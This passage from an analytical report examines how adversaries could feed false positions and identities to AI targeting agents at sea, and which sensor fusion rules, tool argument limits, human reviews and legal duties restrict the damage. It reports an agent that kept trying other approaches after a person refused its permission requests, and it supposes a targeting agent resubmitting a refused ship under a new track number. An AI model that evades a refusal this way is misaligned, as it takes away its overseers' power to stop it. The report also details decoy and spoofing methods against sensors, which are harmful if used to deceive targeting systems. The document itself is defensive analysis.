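The researchers did not test the three together. They argue for combining them because each attack works on one type of sensor, so a printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar. They also warn against simple majority votes, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly. The car's software also discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her, which happened at least six times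 in 5.6 seconds. The report recommends software that keeps a running model of the objects around it and matches new detections to old ones regardless of their current classification.

One of the report's calculations shows how easy it is to assume independence. The researchers calculate that even if an attack fooled the camera's model 99% of the time, the model would still spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. A footnote says this assumes uncorrelated errors, but consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a pattern that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

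The finding also covers only half of the problem. The researchers left decoys for future work, partly because of limited time and their sponsor's preference. Combining sensors affects hiding and planting in opposite ways, as three possible rules for three independent sensors show:

| The agent accepts a target if | Sensors to deceive to plant a false target | Sensors to deceive to hide a real one |
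|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 1 | 3 |
| Any two report it | 2 | 2 |
| All three report it | 3 | 1 |

With *n* sensors and a rule that requires *k* of them to agree, an enemy must deceive *k* to plant a target and *n* − *k* + 1 to hide one. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so a stricter rule makes targets harder to plant but easier to hide, and only adding separate sources can raise both numbers. RAND's argument is strongest when *k* = 1, because the enemy must then deceive every sensor to hide a target. But under that rule, one false broadcast could lead a targeting agent to nominate a target.

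### Newer tests and coordinated decoys

Tests on self-driving cars give a less favourable picture than RAND's. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models that combine a camera with radar, degrading one sensor at a time. If the sensors backed each other up, the intact one should have limited the damage.

Detection scores fell much less when the radar data was false than when the camera images were blurred. The strongest vertical blurring cut the scores of the two object-detection models by about a quarter, from 0.363 to 0.272 and from 0.473 to 0.354. It also raised the average error of the distance-estimation models to between two and five times its normal level. When the researchers added 50% more radar points to simulate ghost objects, the detection scores fell only from 0.380 to 0.372 and from 0.575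 to 0.537.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' design. The object detectors typically propose objects from the camera image, then keep only the radar points that match those proposals. The models resist false radar data largely because they ignore much of it, which also means the radar can do little to correct a false image. The camera can therefore determine the result even when both sensors are working. A drone that looks only where an earlier track sent it has a similar weakness.

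The attacks in these tests were designed to degrade overall performance, not to plant a particular object in a particular place, and none affected both sensors at once. The results therefore probably understate what a coordinated enemy could do. No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well combined military sensors perform against decoys.

Other research on cars has attacked several sensors together. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects deceived a camera and a laser scanner at the same time and evaded every tested detector that combined the two. In a 2024 study, a single object deceived a camera, a laser scanner and a radar. These results weaken RAND's statement that adversarial attacks are "currently limited to a single modality", although a car's sensors are much closer to the object than a military aircraft's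 would be. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), another survey, describes an attack on a device that measures its own tilt with three sensors. The attackers controlled the tilt reading by directing magnetic and acoustic signals at all three sensors in a particular order. The survey still concludes that combining sensors makes simple attacks harder.

An enemy can build a coordinated decoy at sea without knowing anything about AI models. It could take an old boat of roughly the right length, fit it with dummy mines and metal reflectors, and have it broadcast a suitable name. The radar, the camera and the AIS receiver would all locate the boat correctly but identify it as a minelayer. The boat would pass even the strictest rule in the table, with three votes out of three.

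The best source to add is one that this boat does not already deceive. An underwater microphone might show that its engine sounds wrong, so the enemy would have to copy the engine noise too. Satellite pictures from the previous week might show that it came from a fishing port. The enemy cannot change those pictures afterwards, though a patient one could have moved the boat to a naval base in advance. Another camera, even a better one, would add much less.

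### Targets that only one sensor sees

Many real targets will have no corroboration. The minelayer may work at night with its transmitter off, beyond the range of every sensor except one radar. Marzullo's method doesn't help here, because with one sensor it returns that sensor's own interval if *f* = 0 and cannot return anything if *f* = 1. A rule that requires two independent sources would protect the minelayer as long as it stayed hidden from the second, which is another form of denial by failed checks.

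The lack of a second report is strong evidence that the first is false only if the other sensor would probably have seen the ship. Suppose a drone searches the position and finds nothing. If it would spot a real ship 90% of the time in clear weather and never reports one that isn't there, finding nothing cuts the odds that the ship is there to a tenth of what they were. In thick fog, where it might spot the ship only 10% of the time, the odds fall by just a tenth. An agent that receives only "not confirmed" cannot tell these cases apart, so the drone's report should include how likely it was to spot a ship if one was there.

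The agent can also look for a second source. A commander might let one sensor's report justify the drone flight in line 4 but require separate evidence for the nomination in line 5. A single false report could then still trigger the flight. Sending the drone by an unexpected route or at an unexpected time would make it harder for the enemy to have a decoy ready. If the drone finds the ship, its camera can supply a second position, as long as the drone doesn't just copy the coordinates the agent gave it or rely on a satellite navigation signal the enemy can counterfeit.

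## Limits on the values a tool will accept

When only one radar can detect the minelayer, the agent may have to act on a position that nothing else confirms. The commander can still limit the damage a false position could do with a *permitted range*, the set of argument values that a tool will accept. Software refuses any call with a value outside the range. This check doesn't require knowing whether a value is true, so it works the same way against an enemy, a faulty radar and a commander's typing error.

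### The worst outcome inside the range

Let *v* be the arguments of one nomination (a place, a time and a track number), *w* the real situation at sea, and L(*v*, *w*) the harm that a strike on *v* would do. If the tool accepts only values in the range R, then

L(*v*, *w*) ≤ max L(*v*′, *w*), taken over every *v*′ in R.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the enemy's data, so even an enemy who has forged every track and fooled every sensor can't cause more harm than the worst value in R would, provided the enemy had no part in choosing R.

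For the maritime-watch agent, R could combine several limits, shown here with invented numbers. The commander approves strikes in a 20-by-20-kilometre block of the 100-by-100-kilometre watch area. Three exclusion zones lie inside the block: a ferry route 20 kilometres long and 4 wide, a circle of 3-kilometre radius around an anchored hospital ship, and a circle of 5-kilometre radius around a friendly patrol ship. If the zones don't overlap, they leave 213 square kilometres, about 2% of the watch area. The tool accepts strike times only between 06:00 and 18:00, and at most two nominations in that period.

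A cruise ship with 1,200 people on board is outside the block. The ferry carries 300 people, the hospital ship 200 and the patrol ship 40, and all three are inside their zones. The rest of the block contains the minelayer, a dredger with a crew of 25, and four fishing boats with six people each. The table shows how many people the agent could wrongly kill if each strike destroys one vessel.

| Limits in force | Worst single strike | Worst two strikes |
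|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Approved block | 300 | 500 |
| Approved block and exclusion zones | 25 | 31 |

Without the cap on nominations, the last figure would rise to 49, because the enemy could have the agent nominate the dredger and all four fishing boats.

The circle around the patrol ship has to allow for the ship's movement between the check and the strike. At 15 knots the ship covers 4.6 kilometres in ten minutes, and the other 400 metres of the radius allow for blast and position error. If an hour could pass, the radius would have to be 28 kilometres and the circle would cover most or all of the block, so a nomination has to expire quickly. A similar zone around the air controller would have stopped the 2001 strike near Kandahar.

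A tool must check some limits together. If the last ferry docks at 16:00, the commander might allow strikes on the ferry route from 16:30. A tool that checked the place and the time separately would accept a strike on the route at noon, since the route is sometimes acceptable and noon is an acceptable time elsewhere. The tool also needs a reliable clock, because an enemy who falsified the time could make it accept strikes on the route before 16:30.

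Every limit also gives the minelayer a way to avoid nomination. It can work inside the ferry route, or its side can put out two decoys to use up the day's nominations. An officer can lift a limit in such a case, but then the original maximum no longer applies.

### Setting the range

Research on civilian agents offers ways to build such limits, though none of the systems below was designed for weapons. *ToolFence* (2026) describes using a language-model call to turn the user's request into a contract before the agent starts work. The model sees only the request and the tool descriptions. For each tool argument, the contract fixes the value in advance, requires it to come from a particular field of a particular tool's result, or lets the agent choose it. The contract also limits how many times each tool may run.

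A PACT-style contract for `nominate` that accepts any radar position would let a false echo through, so it would also need to limit positions to the approved block. A language model writes the contract and may get it wrong, so a commander would do better to set the limits for a strike directly.

*SafeHarness* (2026) adds expiry through software that issues a token for each tool. Each token lapses after a set time or number of uses. If the software detects an attack, it withdraws the most destructive tools first. A watch agent could similarly lose `nominate` and keep `read_tracks`, but an enemy could then trigger the detection on purpose to stop nominations.

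In drug discovery, *Mozi* (2026) uses hard constraints to limit an agent's actions. Some of these constraints govern the format of tool arguments, because models often produce plausible arguments that crash the laboratory's software. A format rule would not stop a false position that is correctly formatted.

The range is harder to fix in advance when it depends on moving ships. Suppose the ferry's exclusion zone follows the position that the ferry broadcasts. The minelayer's crew could forge that broadcast and move the zone away from the ferry. Engineers can prevent this by letting untrusted data shrink the range but never widen it. If R′ is a subset of R, the maximum over R′ can't exceed the maximum over R. The software would keep the fixed zone along the ferry route and add a second one around the broadcast position. A forged broadcast could then protect the minelayer, but it couldn't remove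 the fixed zone that protects the ferry.

### Checks that armed forces already make

Armed forces had rules about target data long before they had AI agents. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets policy for two of the main checks. The later edition that the military uses is classified, according to Defense Daily, so outsiders must rely on older public versions for details.

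A *no-strike list* records places and objects that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Planners check proposed targets against the list, which works as an exclusion zone but covers only what someone has entered.

In certified coordinate measurement, which the US military calls *mensuration*, a trained analyst finds the object in accurately surveyed images and reads off its latitude, longitude and height. The best of the six US accuracy categories allows a horizontal error of up to 20 feet. The analyst measures whichever object the request identifies, so the method can give accurate coordinates for the wrong building.

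A *collateral-damage estimate* predicts the harm to civilians and civilian property around a target. Planners work out what the weapon's effects could reach, whether another weapon or angle of attack would spare it, and, if not, how many people the strike might kill. The American method has five levels. The first includes validating the target, and in the last, planners estimate casualties using different population figures for day and night.

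Commanders have sometimes worked under a numerical cap on expected civilian deaths, which comes close to a limit on L itself. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Defense Daily, defended such caps because they force a conversation about what is acceptable. US doctrine dropped them in 2018, and the Pentagon says its estimates are rigorous without them. A cap would restrict only the estimate, which can be systematically too low. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as a decision-support tool and not a restriction, and an estimate used that way doesn't guarantee a maximum.

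US doctrine also distinguishes *vetting*, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, from *validation*, which tests whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

The checks differ in which substituted values they would catch:

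| Check | False coordinate | False identity | False time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | Catches one that falls on a listed place | Catches one if the real object is listed and someone recognises it | Misses it |
| Certified measurement | Catches one for a fixed object that images show | Misses it | Misses it |
| Collateral-damage estimate | Catches one that raises the expected harm | Misses it | Catches one that raises the expected harm |
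| Vetting and validation | Catch one that other intelligence contradicts | Catch one that other intelligence contradicts | Catch one that other intelligence contradicts |

These checks protect the surveyed bridge well. If an enemy changed its coordinates by 500 metres, an analyst measuring the bridge would notice immediately. The checks protect the minelayer much less, because it moves and a list of fixed sites contains little about ships. Hospital ships are a partial exception, because the Second Geneva Convention requires their owners to give the other side each ship's name and description ten days before using it. As with the ferry company's list, the software must still link each name to the right track. Protection against false data about a moving target therefore depends mostly on vetting and validation, which use the same sensors and intercepts as the agent.

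A false time can even help a strike pass. If planners read in an intercept that a dockside office will be empty at night, they will use the night-time population and get a low estimate. The calculation doesn't check whether a night shift still works there.

### False values inside the range and objects missing from it

A strike on the dredger in the example passes every limit, because the ship has real coordinates, lies inside the approved block and is in no exclusion zone. The range does limit the harm, since 25 deaths are fewer than 300, but the strike would still hit a dredger rather than a minelayer.

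AI can also misidentify a target without enemy interference. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Those figures are old for AI, but however low the error rate, a range check would not catch a misidentified vehicle inside an approved area.

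The figure of 25 is also only as good as the commander's knowledge of what is in the block. If an excursion boat with 80 people has sailed in unnoticed, the worst single strike rises from 25 to 80. The range R is exactly the same as before, and no alarm sounds. To promise a maximum in advance, the commander has to take it over every situation that might be true:

max L(*v*, *w*), taken over every *v* in R and every *w* in W,

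where W is the set of situations the commander considers possible. An unlisted school or an unexpected boat is a situation missing from W. Two well-known strikes show how that can happen when the reference data itself is wrong.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. The CIA had proposed the target because it mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, which was about 300 metres away.

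George Tenet, the CIA's director, gave Congress the official account that July. Officers had the target agency's correct street address but no reliable way to turn it into a location. They estimated the building's position from the numbering on nearby streets, a technique too crude for aiming bombs. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases planners used to check targets still listed its old site. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues about it beforehand, but the strike went ahead.

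By this account, the coordinates were accurate for the building that the bombs hit, so better measurement would not have helped. A range check would have used the old address and protected the wrong part of the city. The planners could check several databases, but the same out-of-date fact made all of them wrong, much like the three reports that trace back to one ship's broadcast.

China rejected the explanation. In October 1999, the British newspaper The Observer cited NATO sources who said NATO bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied this. Neither account involves Yugoslavia planting a false location, and no public evidence shows that it did.

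### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a Revolutionary Guards base in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168. The US military has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the military had still not released its investigation by 26 November.

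NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles hit where they were aimed, and the false value was the building's identity. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that the US acted with "recklessness" in failing to verify the target. That is an accusation of a war crime, but it doesn't mean that the planners knew the building was a school. American officials have told reporters that the strike was an accident.

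Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The US had once classified the building as part of a naval facility. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the planners reportedly used seven-year-old images. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.

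*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) also relays claims by CNN's sources that the target-development software had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". A warning that an officer can dismiss doesn't limit how old the intelligence can be. If the reports are right, a tool that refused every target whose use nobody had confirmed in the past year would have refused this one. It would also have delayed many others at a time when, as O'Connor notes, the US was striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The commander would have had to decide openly which of them could wait.

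The role of AI remains in dispute. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon review lists reliance on Palantir's AI system as a contributing factor, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. These accounts can all be true if people entered and kept the wrong data, and software then helped them act on it quickly. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often go unchallenged in such cases and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

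None of the published accounts suggests that Iran deceived the planners. The correct information was publicly visible. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes dozens of online photos of the pupils, and a wall with bright murals between the school and the base.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. An enemy could exploit this by adding fake schools to public maps. But if public data can only remove places from the permitted range, the fake schools would shield military sites without putting real schools at greater risk.

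### Wrong looks and unwatched water

A tasking agent can work with a much wider range of values. If line 4 of the maritime plan sends a drone to an empty patch of sea, the drone can turn round and come back. The worst outcome of a single call is usually a wasted flight, or a lost drone if the enemy has lured it within reach of air defences. An exclusion zone around those defences limits the risk of losing a drone. Wasted flights matter when there are many of them, and no limit on coordinates stops an enemy from sending drones to one plausible place after another.

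For example, a navy might have enough drones for 12 flights a day. Honest reports call for eight flights, one of them to the minelayer, and a flight to the right place always finds the ship. The enemy adds *m* false reports, each calling for one more flight. The agent can't tell false reports from honest ones, so it chooses among all of them at random. If all 12 flights follow reports, the chance of finding the minelayer is 12/(8 + *m*), or 100% if *m* is four or less.

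The commander could instead reserve four flights for patrols that no report can redirect. If each patrol has an independent 30% chance of spotting the minelayer, the chance of finding it becomes

1 − (1 − *q*) · 0.7⁴,

where *q* is 8/(8 + *m*), the chance that one of the other eight flights goes to the minelayer.

| False reports per day | All 12 flights follow reports | Eight follow reports, four patrol |
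|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 92% |
| 16 | 50% | 84% |
| 40 | 25% | 80% |

With enough false reports, the first arrangement finds almost nothing, while the second still finds at least 76%. When the enemy sends only four false reports, however, the second finds eight percentage points less than the first. The 76% minimum no longer holds if the minelayer's crew can learn when the patrols fly and stay in harbour until they have passed, so the commander should vary the patrol times.

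A separate allowance for each kind of source would protect more of the remaining flights. If ship broadcasts can trigger at most three flights a day, a thousand forged broadcasts in a day waste no more than three flights. But honest broadcasts compete for the same three flights, so a flood of forgeries can still make the agent miss a ship that only its broadcast would have revealed.

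## What a person approving the action can and must check

An agent restricted to a permitted range can still nominate the dredger instead of the minelayer. Armed forces usually reply that a person will catch such a mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US forces in the Middle East, who wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the same principle in Israel's forces, where only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

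These statements specify who decides. The decision can protect people from a false value only if the officer has information that the enemy did not shape, time to use it, and freedom to refuse.

### How much an approval adds

Let *a* be the chance that an officer approves a correct nomination, and *b* the chance that the same officer approves a false one. An approval then changes the odds that a nomination is correct:

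odds after approval = odds before approval × *a*/*b*.

Suppose 10 of every 100 nominations are false. If the officer approves 90% of the correct nominations and 30% of the false ones, 81 correct and 3 false nominations are approved, so one approved nomination in 28 is false. If the officer approves the same percentage of both, whether 90% or a more sceptical 40%, one approved nomination in ten is still false. The sceptical officer stops more false strikes, but only by refusing correct ones at the same rate.

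In the maritime plan, the officer receives a track number, coordinates, a time window and a picture. If a false nomination can produce the same screen as a true one, and the officer has no other information, *a* and *b* are equal no matter how carefully the officer reads the screen.

### Read-back and the independent look

In close air support, aircraft strike targets near friendly troops, and a controller usually tells the crew where the target is. *JP 3-09.3*, the US doctrine for these strikes, requires the crew to read back the target's elevation and location and any restrictions, by voice or data link. The controller listens for differences. Let *x* be the target's true location, *v* the location the controller sends, and *r* the location the crew receives. Read-back tests whether

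*r* = *v*.

Reading the coordinates back catches a misheard digit or a typing error in the cockpit. It does not test whether the transmitted location *v* matches the true location *x*, because nothing in the exchange contains the true location. At Kandahar in 2001, the coordinates sent were the controller's own position, and the crew could have read them back perfectly.

An approval screen that asks an officer to confirm a latitude and longitude is an even weaker check if the officer has no original coordinates to compare them with. Making the officer retype the numbers would show that the officer had paid attention to them, but not that they were correct.

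To check a target independently, a person starts by looking at the scene. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes two ways of attacking. In one, the crew enters precise coordinates and drops weapons on them, which is useful when cloud hides the ground. In the other, the coordinates are usually imprecise, and the controller talks the crew onto a target that they find by eye or with a sensor. The second way gives the crew a chance to notice that the target isn't there.

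A description can also mislead. A crew looking for a white lorry near a bridge may settle on the first one they see. A stricter test would be to show the drone's picture to a second officer who has not seen the nomination and, if the target is a ship, ask what kind it is. If the officer answers "a dredger" and the agent named another kind, the disagreement is informative because the agent's answer could not have prompted the officer's.

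| Value | What confirming the screen can catch | What an independent look can catch | What can pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | A copying error | An empty place or the wrong kind of object | A decoy, or a picture from a drone that has misjudged its own position |
| Identity | A mistyped track number | A visible mismatch | A good disguise |
| Time | A wrong date or time zone | A ship that shows no sign of preparing to leave | A false or abandoned plan |

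Pfaff (2026) notes in *Fighting with Data* that an operator can compare a reported tank with the sensor data, but often has nothing to compare an assessment of the enemy's intentions with. This difference helps explain why the time is hardest to check.

### Military experiments on AI advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers have found both. A common fear is that people will approve a machine's recommendations without checking them, but the newest military experiments support this fear less than much of the legal literature does.

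*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

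After adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Both groups failed to act on correct advice far more often than they adopted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that this failure may reflect people's confidence in their first answer as well as distrust of the AI.

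Those estimates come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. The researchers excluded the harder rounds, which hid one of the three features, because nobody could verify the advice. An officer who sees only a latitude and longitude is in much the same position as participants in the excluded rounds.

Cadets also changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. A good test record justifies more trust if it predicts present accuracy, which it may not do for a targeting agent tested only on honest data. The record would still make an officer more likely to accept a false position supplied by the enemy.

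*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested people closer to the real job. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments using a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

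Reluctance to trust software would reduce the number of strikes, but it helps against deception only if officers refuse false nominations more often than true ones. The experiments compared sources of advice and did not test this. More detailed information also removed the gap between the software and the human officers. In the maritime plan, that detail would come from tracks and intercepts, so an enemy who forged them would also supply the reasons that persuade the officer.

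Trained people doing their own jobs are probably less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work. However, Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a month of correct nominations could leave an officer less prepared for a false one.

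### Approval fatigue

A targeting officer may have to approve many requests in one shift. The best measurements of how repetition affects approval decisions come from civilian agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

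Anthropic, which makes the agent, used the study to argue for that automated check. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an officer considering a strike would presumably take more care. But the testers could have seen the danger by reading the command, whereas a false coordinate looks like any other. Repetition only partly explains the approvals, since most testers approved the command even early in a session.

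In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A navy might therefore benefit more from an officer who examines a few important decisions than from one who approves every drone flight with a click. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a manager shouldn't take them as a sign of growing trust.

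*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that fewer approval requests did not lead to better decisions. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, mostly because participants approved them when asked. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. A commander who answers every hard question about targets with "ask the watch officer" would likewise be postponing decisions.

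What the screen shows strongly affects which requests people approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make a total of 960 decisions about an office agent's requests, half of which were harmful. In one example, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it built from raw invoice data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The last column of the table gives *a*/*b*, the approval rate for harmless requests divided by the rate for harmful ones.

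| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | *a*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 |

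The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Both did badly when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each. The overall gain from more information is clearer. If one request in ten were harmful, one approved request in 16 would be harmful with the first screen and one in 33 with the last.

A watch officer could get a similar sentence: "The agent sent the drone here because of the ship's own broadcast, and no other sensor has located the ship." That would help the officer far more than coordinates alone. But Hossain and colleagues assumed an accurate log that the attacker could not change, and the evidence of harm was in that log. A navy's log might contain no sign that a position is false.

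### Time and the freedom to refuse

In the statement, Cooper also praised AI tools for reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. If the tools save time on gathering and formatting data, the officer can spend that time on checking, unless the force uses it to strike more targets. A former senior military official told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*) that pressure to find more targets grows as any conflict goes on. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day.

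The reported 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran average about 342 a day. If one officer spent 33 seconds on each, the median time on Hossain's best screen, a day's reviews would take about three hours. At 20 minutes each, they would take 114 hours and require 15 officers working eight-hour shifts. A commander who promises human review can calculate in advance how many reviewers are needed.

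In 2024, press reports said that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing each person marked by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong, and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, longer reviews would have changed little unless officers could also reject the confidence level their commander had chosen.

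A person's doubts about a target have no effect if that person can't stop the strike, as with the intelligence officer who questioned the Belgrade target. An agent can also undermine a refusal. When one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, the agent kept trying other approaches.

A targeting agent might similarly resubmit a refused ship after the tracking system gives it a new number. Suppose each reviewer has a 24.2% chance of approving a false nomination, as on Hossain's best screen, and three reviewers see it without knowing about earlier refusals. The chance that at least one approves is

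1 − (1 − 0.242)³ ≈ 56%.

The system should therefore attach a refusal to the ship and its evidence as well as to the track number. It should also treat silence as a refusal, so that a busy officer does not approve a strike by missing a deadline.

### What a person can add

The best case for human review is that a person can use knowledge that no sensor supplied. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new warning system, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Only the radar check was a second measurement of the event, while the argument about five missiles came from an understanding of how an enemy would behave.

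A watch officer may know that the dredger has worked in the same channel all week, or that the enemy needs that channel for its own supply ships tomorrow and would probably not want it mined. An enemy writing false reports may not have anticipated either fact. Pfaff describes a more active role, in which soldiers see an odd formation of armoured vehicles, suspect a feint or a hidden weapon nearby, and direct a search for signals that would distinguish the two. A reviewer who can order a new observation can raise *a*/*b* even when the original screen shows no clue.

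Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, in a perfect world, people could leave technical details to the AI system and spend more time on matters such as legal compliance. It also points out that the system does the sensing, targeting and parts of the judgment before the person decides.

Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* argues that algorithms increasingly determine which information people see and which targets get priority, even where a commander keeps formal authority. This is the main objection to relying on human review. In the earlier example, the minelayer's disguise misled the agent, so the officer saw only the dredger. A good officer might refuse to approve the dredger, but that wouldn't reveal the minelayer.

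The navy could also show officers the rejected tracks, but reading them all would use up the time the agent saved. Instead, a separate team could examine a random sample each day. This would reveal some of what the agent tends to miss, though probably too late for the ship in question.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and has no special protection. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An officer without the power to refuse an attack can't carry out that second duty alone, so someone else in the chain of command must be able to cancel or suspend it.

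Several states have defined "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account military and humanitarian considerations. The duty therefore grows with the means available. A force with an idle drone overhead can reasonably do more than one with no aircraft, and a force that could have waited an hour must be able to explain why it did not wait.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states, also binds countries outside a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross included the duty to verify in its 2005 study of customary law. The US government disputed the study's methods but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Watson, citing the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, adds that commanders must decide in good faith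 on the information available at the time. Under a July 2023 revision of the manual, they must also presume that people and objects are protected unless that information indicates otherwise. The dispute is thus mostly about how much checking the law requires and who bears the risk when a target's status is in doubt.

A slightly different rule applies to the maritime example. Most of Article 57 concerns attacks that may affect civilians on land, but for operations at sea it requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of naval law by a group of experts, calls for all feasible measures to find out whether non-military objects are in the area of an attack. Either rule would benefit the dredger's crew.

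None of these rules makes a strike unlawful merely because it was mistaken, but people find that principle hard to apply. Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?* describes an experiment by the legal scholars Levy and Broude, who gave participants the same facts about a proposed strike but told some that civilians had died and others that none had. The outcome influenced judgments of legality in every group. A record of what the officer saw, made before the strike, would help investigators avoid the same error.

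### Lawful ruses and unlawful ones

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. Article 37 of the protocol permits *ruses*, and its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids *perfidy*, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting and then betraying a belief that the law protects someone. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire commits perfidy. The false water-shortage message before Midway was a ruse, because it invited no belief about legal protection.

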